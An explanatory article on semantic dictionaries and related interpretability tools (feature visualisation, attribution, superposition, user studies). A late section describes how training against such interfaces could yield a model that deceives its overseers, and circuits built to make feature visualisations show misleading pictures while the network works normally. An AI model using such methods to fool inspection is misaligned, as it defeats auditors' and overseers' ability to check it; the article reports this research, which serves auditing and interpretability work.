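# Semantic dictionaries: interfaces that show what a neural network's neurons respond to

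## Hidden activations and the ways to give them meaning

A semantic dictionary is an interface that pairs each of a neural network's internal units with something a person can read (a picture, a few example inputs, or a short written label). For a given input, it sorts these entries by how strongly each unit responds. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for an interface to an image-recognition network, and researchers have since built similar interfaces for language models. This work is part of interpretability, which *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines as the ability to explain a network in terms a human understands.

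A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The input and output layers are easy to interpret. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the output layer holds a probability for each label, such as "Labrador retriever". The layers in between are called hidden layers. Training determines what their neurons detect, and nobody assigns those neurons a meaning. A hidden layer's readout for a single photograph therefore consists of tens of thousands of lines like "channel 212 fired at 7.1", which are accurate but which a person can't interpret.

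### The activation cube

Convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s, run the same set of detectors at every position of the image. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore picture a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel, meaning the detector. A neuron is a single cell of the cube: one channel at one position. (Many papers use "neuron" or "unit" for the whole channel, which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

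*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studies a network with a layer of 384 channels on a 13 by 13 grid of positions, which makes 64,896 neurons. There are a few natural ways to cut this cube of activations. Fixing a position, say (5, 7), gives a column of 384 numbers called the activation vector, which is the layer's full response at that position. Fixing a channel gives a sheet of 169 numbers, in effect a heat map of where that detector fired. The column leaves out the rest of the image, and the sheet leaves out every other detector. A list of all the single neurons leaves out nothing but is far too long to read.

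A language model has a simpler version of the same object, because text has one axis of position where an image has two. Text enters the model as word pieces (short words, or fragments of longer ones), and each hidden layer holds one activation vector per word piece. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in BERT, a 2018 Google model. Each activation vector in BERT has 768 numbers, so a sentence of twelve word pieces gives a 12 by 768 table at each layer.

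### Pictures made by optimisation

Feature visualisation is a way of constructing an image that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. The procedure starts from random noise. Software computes the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats; Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 such steps for each image. The target is the image

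x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x (or, for a channel, its activations added up over all positions), R(x) is a penalty for looking unlike a natural image, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The optimisation needs the penalty, or regulariser, because so many images are possible that a great many activate the neuron strongly while resembling nothing, and unconstrained optimisation finds these. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the result as a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of fine-grained noise. Researchers have tried many remedies. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes the noise but also discourages genuine edges. Randomly shifting, scaling and rotating the image a little before each step removes patterns that activate the neuron only in one exact alignment. Running the optimisation through an image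 generator trained on real photographs gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it hard to know which details came from the network under study and which from the generator.

Optimisation helps separate the features that activate a neuron from those that merely appear alongside them. A pattern appears in the optimised image because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph that activates a dog neuron may also contain a lawn. The drawback is that optimisation typically yields one extreme image, which may not be typical of the inputs the neuron responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to random static, but its "optimal" input may be a plain grey square that looks nothing like that static.

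There is evidence of this gap in ordinary networks too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier whose output neurons have known meanings because each one corresponds to a class label. They compared the activations in earlier layers from a synthesised "cat" image with those from real cat photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised image's activations resembled those from real cats about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. They advise using synthesised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and showing real examples alongside.

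### Real examples

Dataset examples need no optimisation. Software runs the network over a large collection of real inputs, ranks them by the neuron's activation, and displays the top ones. These examples are natural and varied. One can also look further down the ranking at inputs that activate the neuron only moderately, which a synthesised image does not show. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, a detector in an early layer may fire on a single patch, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays the top patches instead of the top images.

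The weakness of interpreting a neuron by its top examples is that the interpretation depends on the collection searched. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Any one of these lists would have persuaded most people that they knew what the neuron responded to. This neuron was not unusual, since the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

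Both problems remain with newer models. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between searching a finite dataset and optimisation. In a dataset search, a small change in the cut-off can swap the examples and so change what the neuron seems to respond to. Optimisation activates the neuron strongly, but with unnatural images. The paper's method uses the neuron's activation to steer a diffusion model, a type of image generator, towards plausible images that are more likely to activate the neuron strongly. This is a sophisticated regulariser, and how realistic the images look still depends partly on the generator.

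### Written labels

A neuron's label usually comes from dataset examples. In the pipeline of *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), software collects up to five of the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and a language model completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The model then receives fresh examples, some that fire the neuron and some drawn at random, and marks which ones fit the label. The label's F1 score is high only if the model marks most of the examples that fire the neuron and few that don't.

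Labels are quick to read, and a person can search thousands of them, which isn't possible with pictures alone, but they omit detail. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found that they seem to differ in droopiness, length and surroundings. Labelling them all "floppy ears" would hide those differences. A label also reflects any bias in the examples it is based on. For example, someone who saw only the Quora sentences would have labelled neuron 221 "questions about songs".

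Early results were poor. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, a figure cited in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. Better labelling may not have helped much, because many neurons have no short description.

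### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One channel in GoogLeNet responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. A neuron with many facets instead responds to different aspects of one idea. For example, Nguyen and colleagues show an output neuron for "grocery store" that fires for rows of produce and also for a storefront seen from the car park. No single idea covers foxes and cars, so an accurate entry for the GoogLeNet channel has to show a mixture.

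The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two hidden neurons and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones and represented them at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from nine inputs in ten, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

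Suppose the five features are the ones below. Each row gives the two neurons' activations when only that feature is present, at strength 1.

| Feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cat faces | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Car bodies | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Printed text | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Water | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 2 fires for both cat faces and car bodies because the network happened to pack these two unrelated features into the same neuron.

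Packing features this way can produce false readings. A later layer can check for grass by measuring how far the activation vector extends in the grass direction. With only a cat face in the image, the result should be 0 but is 0.31, an error Elhage and colleagues call interference. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 and setting any negative result to 0, which still leaves 0.69 when grass alone is present. But if a cat face and water appear together, their interference adds up to 0.62, so the network registers grass that is not there even after the subtraction. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together.

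It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition as a hypothesis. Also, not every neuron with two meanings is evidence of superposition. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank may just encode the word "bank", and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared between two senses of a word encoded the word itself.

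### Changing the basis

A second reason for caution is that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For example, two neurons could represent just two features, with cat faces along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and car bodies along (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, but neuron 1 fires for both.

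The problem here is the choice of axes, and a change of basis fixes it. A basis is a set of directions used to write down an activation vector. By default, there is one direction per neuron. If the two neurons' activations are (5, 1), the same vector measured along the two feature directions is 4.24 for cat faces and 2.83 for car bodies. This changes nothing in the network and loses no information, but each number is now worth labelling because it measures a single feature.

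Whether single neurons are a good default depends on the layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes the neuron directions special and may push features to align with them. In GoogLeNet, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage for neurons in BERT. Two annotators agreed that the sentences that activated them most strongly showed a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. This result is a reason to be less confident in tests based on whether a direction looks meaningful.

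Rotating the axes cannot rescue the pentagon. Two axes at a time will never match five directions, so a clean description needs more directions than there are neurons. (Strictly, such a set is no longer a basis in the mathematician's sense, but interpretability researchers use the word loosely.)

### Fewer parts, or a flat map

These interfaces use two kinds of dimensionality reduction for different purposes. One is factorising, which approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few parts, where each part is a set of neurons that tend to fire together. The parts are still in the network's own space, so a person can visualise one, measure its strength on a new input, or add the parts together to get roughly the original activations. The approximation loses whatever does not fit into the chosen number of parts.

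The other operation places points on a flat map. UMAP, the most common method today, finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges all the points on a plane so that neighbours stay close. The map's axes mean nothing, and the distance between two far-apart clusters means little. A map helps people notice groups, which they should then check in the original space. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their four text collections formed separate clusters on a UMAP plot, which would explain why neuron 221's apparent meaning kept changing. They then trained a simple classifier on the full 768 numbers to confirm that the collections were separate in the original space too.

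Nguyen and colleagues used both operations, one after the other, to find the facets of a neuron. They took the 4,096-number activation vectors of its images and reduced each to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard factorisation. They then projected the results onto a plane with t-SNE, an older method similar to UMAP, and picked out ten clusters. For each cluster, they started feature visualisation from the average of 15 of its images instead of from random noise.

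### Two senses of "dictionary"

In "semantic dictionary", the word "dictionary" means a lookup table. The reader looks up a neuron and finds a picture, some examples or a label, as they would look up a word in a bilingual dictionary.

In "dictionary learning", a dictionary is a set of directions. The usage comes from signal processing, and Barez and colleagues trace it through decades of work on sparse coding. A dictionary learning method searches for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them, which is the kind of decomposition the pentagon requires. The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions at a time. Training produces a dictionary of thousands of directions, which, like channel 212, have no definitions attached.

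Semantic dictionaries can be used with sparse autoencoders, since a lookup table works in any basis. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) combines them using Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma language models. It shows how a language model can label each of 16,384 learned directions from its strongest examples, and plots all the directions on a UMAP map. A large share of them concern programming and code.

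## The 2018 semantic dictionary: one picture for each neuron

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came out in March 2018 in Distill, an online journal whose articles contained interactive figures. It demonstrates its interfaces on GoogLeNet, and its main example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy next to a kitten. Alexander Mordvintsev built early versions of these interfaces in 2015 that combined activations with feature visualisation. Chris Olah generalised them in 2017 and added attribution, and Olah and Ian Johnson coined the name "semantic dictionary".

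In a blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan said the aim was to replace readouts like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with ones like "the floppy ear detector fired".

### Looking up one position

Several of the examples use the layer mixed4d, the sixth of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks. It has 528 channels on a 14 by 14 grid of positions, which makes 103,488 neurons. The interface needs only 528 pictures for this layer because one picture serves all 196 neurons of a channel. Making the pictures for GoogLeNet's main layers takes a few hours on a graphics processor. This happens once, before anyone opens the interface, and the same pictures work for every photograph.

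The rest is a lookup:

1. Run the photograph through GoogLeNet and record the activations in mixed4d.
2. Pick a position, which the viewer does by moving the cursor over the photograph, and take the activation vector there.
3. Pair each of its 528 numbers with the stored picture for that channel.
4. Sort the pairs by activation, largest first.
5. Show the top few pictures, each with a bar whose length gives the activation. The code released with the article shows four.

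Here is an example with invented numbers. The cursor is on the puppy's ear. The activation is 1.5 for channel 19, 5.0 for channel 87, 7.1 for channel 212, 2.4 for channel 340, 0.3 for channel 455 and zero for every other channel. The stored pictures for these five channels show grass, short fur, a floppy ear, a dog's snout and a striped texture, respectively. After the channels are sorted by activation, the viewer sees a floppy ear (7.1), short fur (5.0), a snout (2.4) and grass (1.5). The striped texture comes fifth and doesn't appear.

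This procedure leaves the interpretation of the stored pictures to the viewer, who decides, for example, that a brown drooping shape is an ear.

Sorting by raw activation can also rank less informative channels higher, because channels may have different typical levels. Suppose the fur channel reaches 5.0 on half of all photographs, while the snout channel reaches 2.4 on one in a thousand. The snout is then the more informative entry, but it still comes third.

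### A picture for every position

A dictionary for one position covers a small patch of the photograph. To show the whole photograph at once, the article uses an activation grid, which has one picture per position, generated without using the stored pictures. *Activation Grids*, a tutorial released with the article, gives the method. At each position, software takes the activation vector v and optimises an image to push the layer's activations in the direction of v. In the invented example, the target is a mixture of 7.1 parts floppy ear, 5.0 parts short fur, 2.4 parts snout and so on, which produces one image combining them. The software repeats this for all 196 positions of mixed4d and tiles the images to match the layout of the photograph.

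Viewers can then compare layers. In an early layer such as mixed3a, the grid for the puppy and kitten consists mostly of edges. By mixed4d it contains shapes and parts of animals, such as ears and snouts.

The picture depends only on the direction of v, not its length. A patch of blank wall that produced the same mixture at a tenth of the strength would get an equally vivid floppy ear. The article corrects for this by making each cell's area proportional to the length of its activation vector. The vector in the example has length √(7.1² + 5.0² + 2.4² + 1.5² + 0.3²), or about 9.1, and the wall's would be about 0.91, so the wall's cell would have a tenth of the area.

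When the software optimises each cell of a grid separately, neighbouring pictures often don't match. One dog snout faces left and the next faces right, because a vector deep in the network fits both. *Activation Grids* therefore sorts the 196 vectors into six overlapping groups, gives each group a shared image, and makes each cell's picture a blend of the shared images and an image of its own. Any cell can still produce any picture, but similar vectors now lead to similar pictures more easily. The grid looks much more coherent, but some of that coherence comes from the rendering method, so a row of snouts all facing left doesn't show that the layer has recorded which way the puppy is facing.

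*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* later extended this technique from single photographs to a map of everything a layer responds to.

### From activation to effect

A neuron can fire strongly and make no difference to the answer. To find out which ones matter, the article adds attribution, and it uses about the simplest kind there is:

attribution of neuron i = hᵢ × ∂y/∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation and y is an output, such as the network's score for "Labrador retriever". The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which y changes with hᵢ. The formula is a linear approximation because it assumes that this rate stays constant down to zero activation. A position's attribution is the sum over its 528 channels, and a channel's attribution is the sum over its 196 positions.

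The table continues the invented example from the puppy's ear.

| Entry | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Attribution, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 7.1 | 0.20 | 1.42 | −0.10 | −0.71 |
| Short fur | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Dog snout | 2.4 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.30 | −0.72 |
| Grass | 1.5 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

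The short-fur neuron has the second highest activation but adds almost nothing to the Labrador score, since many other animals have short fur. The snout neuron activates half as strongly but adds twelve times as much. The grass neuron lowers the score slightly.

Most attribution interfaces before 2018 were saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the output. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues object that a saliency map covers only one class at a time and that a pixel is a poor unit of explanation, because its meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness and contrast. Their interface instead computes the attribution from each position in a hidden layer to all 1,000 of GoogLeNet's classes. It compresses each position's 1,000 numbers with dimensionality reduction, so a single overlay can show which positions support which kinds of answer. When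 the viewer points at a position, a legend lists the classes that position supports most.

The output y can be a class or a neuron in a later hidden layer. If it is a neuron, the same formula estimates how much an earlier neuron contributed to it. In the channel version of the interface, clicking on a channel shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it contributes to most. Without a semantic dictionary, the same calculation would produce only a list of numbered channels affecting other numbered channels.

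The formula can give the wrong attribution because the gradient describes only what happens near the current activation. Suppose a later stage computes y = min(h, 3), where h is the neuron's activation. If h is 7.1, changing it slightly doesn't change y, so the gradient and the attribution are both 0. But deleting the neuron would lower y from 3 to 0. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, averages the gradient over the range from 0 to 7.1. Multiplying that average, 3/7.1, by the activation gives an attribution of 3, which equals the drop in y.

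Some of GoogLeNet's layers keep only the strongest activation in each small neighbourhood, which fills the gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns. For the maps of positions, the team spread the gradient over each neighbourhood in proportion to activation and cancelled out the checkerboards. This made the maps easier to read but slightly less faithful to the network's exact gradients.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) later studied attribution to hidden neurons more closely in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They note that activation times gradient is prone to noisy fluctuations, and they use Integrated Gradients as their standard method. When they applied it to ResNet-50, another image classifier, using 50,000 photographs, attribution was concentrated in fewer channels than activation was at every layer they examined. They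 also point out that a highly active neuron can lower the output, but its activation doesn't show this because activations in these networks are never negative.

This matters for the original dictionary because it sorts by activation. Its top entries show what the layer detected most strongly, which readers can easily mistake for the reasons behind the answer. In their experiments, Melander and colleagues also needed to delete fewer channels to stop the network recognising a class when they chose the channels by patterns of attribution instead of patterns of activation.

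### Labrador retriever or tiger cat

The figure that opens *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines these parts to compare two labels for the same photograph, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It shows the mixed4d channels with the most attribution to either class, each with its stored picture and a score for net evidence. When the viewer points at a channel, a heat map shows where in the photograph that channel fired.

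In the invented example, subtracting the tiger cat column from the Labrador column gives 2.13 for the floppy ear, 1.92 for the snout, −0.09 for grass and −0.20 for short fur. At this position, the ear and the snout push the result towards Labrador, while short fur raises both scores but raises the tiger cat score very slightly more. The real interface adds up figures like these over all the positions.

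This is the most useful of the article's interfaces for finding mistakes. If the network had called the photograph a tennis ball, a viewer could look for the channels that favoured "tennis ball" over "Labrador retriever" and see where they fired. This would still give only a hypothesis, since an attribution is an estimate. To confirm it, the viewer would have to change the photograph or switch off the channel and see whether the network's answer changes.

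Scale remains a problem. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each affect the output slightly. Summing over positions or channels shortens the list but loses where something happened or what it was, respectively. They instead merge neurons that fire together into a small number of groups.

### A grammar for such interfaces

The article then describes its interfaces in a common vocabulary, which it calls a grammar. Every interface displays content, such as activations or attributions, in a style, such as feature visualisation or a heat map. The content belongs to a substrate, which is one or more layers of the network. The designer divides the substrate into atoms, which can be neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering transform the content or move it from one substrate to another.

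| Interface | Substrate | Atoms | Content | Presentation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Input layer | Pixels | Attribution to one class | Heat map | None |
| Semantic dictionary | A hidden layer | Neurons | Activations | Feature visualisation | Sort by activation |
| Activation grid | A hidden layer | Positions | Activations | Feature visualisation | Scale by vector length |
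| Class comparison | Layer mixed4d | Channels | Attribution to two classes | Feature visualisation, with heat maps on demand | Filter by attribution |

The grammar is meant to make untried combinations easy to see. For example, the article suggests adding the training photographs as a substrate. An earlier method by Koh and Liang estimates which training photographs most influenced a given classification. Combined with a semantic dictionary, it could show which photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, or to make those detectors raise the Labrador score. The article also suggests showing two models side by side, which would first require finding neurons in one that correspond to neurons in the other.

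Changing the atoms has been the most productive move. The lookup works in any basis, so most later systems keep it and replace the neurons with something else. However, the grammar offers no way to choose between combinations, and it can generate a misleading interface as easily as a good one.

### Pictures or words

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues argue that a network's abstractions are best represented by canonical examples in the network's own medium, which means images for an image classifier and probably sound clips for an audio model. Translating the abstractions into words loses information. For example, GoogLeNet has several different floppy-ear detectors, which would all get the label "floppy ear". They also point out that some familiar sights have no name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions that no human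 has, and there would be no words for those.

The ear example is a convincing argument only against short labels. A longer description, such as "long ears hanging below the jaw, against brown fur", could distinguish the detectors quite well.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, tested how well longer descriptions capture what neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys respond to. They worked with digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to an image. For each neuron, software found the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million with the highest predicted response. A language model wrote a description based on captions of those photographs, and an image generator made new images from the description alone. The team adjusted the position, size and angle of each new image to suit the neuron. In V4, a middle stage of visual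 processing, the best new image had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs for 96.1% of the 205 neurons. Random photographs with the same adjustments reached that level for only 8.8%.

So for nearly every V4 neuron, a few sentences were enough to create an image that the neuron's twin responded to strongly. But being in the top 5% is a looser standard than matching the original 15 photographs, and the twins only predicted these responses, as no monkey saw the new images.

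The same study gives some support to the 2018 position. Similarity between V4 neurons based on the photographs that activated them most correlated with similarity in their neural activity at 0.52. Similarity based on captions of those photographs correlated at 0.36, so the captions had lost some information. Words lost more information at V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, where neurons respond to details such as the exact angle of an edge. Descriptions of what suppresses a V1 neuron worked for only 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs.

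A picture can also convey less than a word, which the article doesn't discuss. The most basic reason is that a picture has to be specific. A feature visualisation of a dog's head could come from a neuron that detects dog heads, one that detects snouts and some of their surroundings, or one that detects a kind of fur found only on heads. The phrase "dog snout", if correct, would show which one it is.

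Pictures are especially bad at showing what doesn't affect a neuron's response. A neuron may respond to eyes against a background of any colour, but every picture of an eye has a particular background colour. Lad and colleagues encountered this problem with one V4 neuron. The description correctly identified an eye-like feature, but the images generated from it didn't fully capture that background colour made no difference to the neuron's response. A varied set of pictures helps, but the viewer then has to work out what they have in common.

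Psychologists draw a similar distinction for human perception. *Linguistic labels cue biological motion perception and misperception* describes the label feedback hypothesis, which holds that a picture or a sound is tied to one particular example, while a word brings to mind the features that distinguish the whole category. In *Spoken words affect visual object recognition*, Morucci, Giannelli and colleagues (2025) played 22 Basque-Spanish bilinguals either a word such as "frog" or the matching natural sound, such as a croak, then asked whether a picture matched it. People answered faster after a word than after a sound, in both their first and second languages. This is only indirect evidence about semantic dictionaries, because the experiment compared words with sounds and used ten categories that everybody already knew. But it does suggest that when a neuron matches a familiar category,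 the word is a good way to convey it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts that people have no word for. They share the 2018 article's premise that machine concepts differ from human ones. They argue that words, unlike pictures, can refer briefly to something complicated and combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a neuron's concept matches the human one. OpenAI's researchers found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, because the neuron's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one.

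Examples are the obvious way to give meaning to a new word for a concept nobody has met before. Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to name a concept is different from understanding it. Pictures and words therefore seem complementary. Pictures are better at showing fine visual detail and things without names, while words are better for describing a neuron's scope, what it ignores, and anything a person wants to search for or discuss.

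### What has to be true for the interface to be trustworthy

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces speculative and says they depend on three conditions. Neurons must have a fairly consistent meaning across inputs, feature visualisation must show that meaning accurately, and attribution must make sense and have at least one reliable method for computing it.

The evidence on consistency comes mostly from the team's earlier work on GoogLeNet. They looked at real photographs from across a neuron's full range of activation, and tried to synthesise varied images that would all make it fire. Many neurons seemed to match a recognisable idea. Many others didn't, including the polysemantic ones, for which the article suggests showing several varied pictures or changing the basis. It also argues that a detector can be useful to think about even if it isn't perfect, and that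 its misfires can be interesting. This is reasonable, but GoogLeNet was a favourable case. The team chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they didn't know why that was.

Of the dictionary's requirements, later work has cast the most doubt on the one that pictures show the meaning accurately. For example, one channel might fire only for floppy ears, while another fires just as strongly for floppy ears and nearly as strongly for car wheels. The same image can activate both channels most strongly, so the dictionary would give them identical entries, and the second entry would mislead a viewer looking at a photograph of a car. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the values of both, doesn't guarantee that someone can predict even whether a new input's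 activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. Pictures could still be informative about the networks that people actually train, but only experiments can show whether they are.

The main problem the article raises with attribution is that a network's output can depend on interactions between neurons. Suppose a Labrador score rises by 4 only when an ear and a snout are both present. Whichever is added second gets credit for all 4 points. Attribution then depends on the path taken from nothing to the full input, and no single number per neuron is correct. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think the problem is minor between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. Over longer distances, attribution from high-level features to the output is, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution back to the pixels, though they give no measurements. They suggest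 that interfaces could display how much the attribution depends on the path.

### Training a model to look right

The article also considers using these interfaces to change a network. A person who judges only a model's answers may miss a problem that rarely shows up in them, such as a subtle bias. With a semantic dictionary, they could also give feedback on how the model reached its answers, and training could reward correct answers reached for the right reasons. This is technically feasible because nearly all the methods involved are differentiable, so an optimiser can adjust the network's weights to change what the interface displays.

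Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues warn that training of this kind optimises the model to look good in the interface, and so may produce a model that misleads its overseers. Suppose reviewers object whenever a picture of a face appears among the reasons for a hiring recommendation. Training could remove the model's reliance on faces, but it could also leave the reliance in place and change the picture, or spread the information over hundreds of channels that never reach the top of the list. The reviewers would see the same improvement in each case.

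Geirhos and colleagues have since shown that a network can have misleading pictures and still work normally. They added a small circuit of six units to GoogLeNet. One unit detects whether the input is a real photograph or a synthesised image, which are easy to tell apart. For photographs, the circuit passes on the signal from a unit that responds to feathers. For synthesised images, it passes on the signal from a different unit, such as one that responds to doughnuts. In normal use, the resulting unit responds to feathers, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. With such circuits, the team replaced the pictures for the whole final layer, in one version with the Mona Lisa, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which doesn't need to detect the type of input, gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy.

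The result shows that good performance on real photographs puts very little constraint on what the pictures look like, but because the researchers built these circuits deliberately, it doesn't show that training against an interface would produce one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor, such as a regulator, shouldn't rely on feature visualisation to check a model that someone else has trained.

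Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues propose that an interface is trustworthy if it doesn't lead its users to wrong conclusions about the model. Testing their own interface against this standard would require finding out what people believe after using it, but the article reports no user study. The evidence it offers is a set of worked examples that the team chose and interpreted. Other researchers later tested whether such pictures help people predict what a neuron will do.

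## Experiments on whether pictures help people predict a neuron

A picture in a semantic dictionary is useful if it helps people predict how a neuron will respond to photographs they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with questions that had right and wrong answers. They studied channels of GoogLeNet instead of single neurons, averaging each channel's activation over all positions in the photograph. They made their synthetic images with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

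### Choosing between two photographs

The participant sees two sets of reference images at the sides of the screen. One set activates a channel strongly and the other activates it as weakly as possible. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant tries to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images are either synthetic images or real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

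Ten people took part in the first experiment, which used nine references in each set. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no references. With photographs, they were more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline, and were surprised that the synthetic images didn't beat it.

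A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number and kind of references. The table gives the accuracy for the smallest and largest sets.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

With the full set of references, the score for photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images was ten points lower. How much synthetic images help is therefore quite uncertain, although photographs scored higher in both experiments.

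The 2018 dictionary shows one synthetic picture per channel and no weakly activating images, so it most closely matches the condition in which people scored 64%. Suppose people either recognise what the channel responds to or guess at random. If they recognise it in a fraction k of trials, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. On this simple model, people recognised the feature in 28% of trials with a single synthetic picture, 46% with a single photograph and 82% with eighteen photographs. The easiest way to improve the dictionary would therefore be to show more images per entry, including some that barely activate the channel.

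Borowski and colleagues also found that people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable than for random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Channels that responded to clear shapes or parts of objects seemed easiest. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer for the harder channels.

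The photographs had an advantage because the images people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, so this is the right thing to test. That's a fair reply, but the task has another weakness. If a channel responds to dogs' snouts and its top photographs all show dogs on lawns, a participant could choose correctly by matching the lawn or just noticing a dog. A later experiment comparing neurons with learned directions was designed to remove this confound. The main argument for synthetic images was that optimisation leaves out irrelevant details like the lawn, but the two-image choice doesn't measure that benefit.

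### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that argument. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square hiding a different part. Software placed one square where it lowered the channel's activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. In the example above, someone who knows that the channel responds to snouts can pick the copy where the snout is visible, while someone who knows only that its photographs show dogs on lawns may have to guess.

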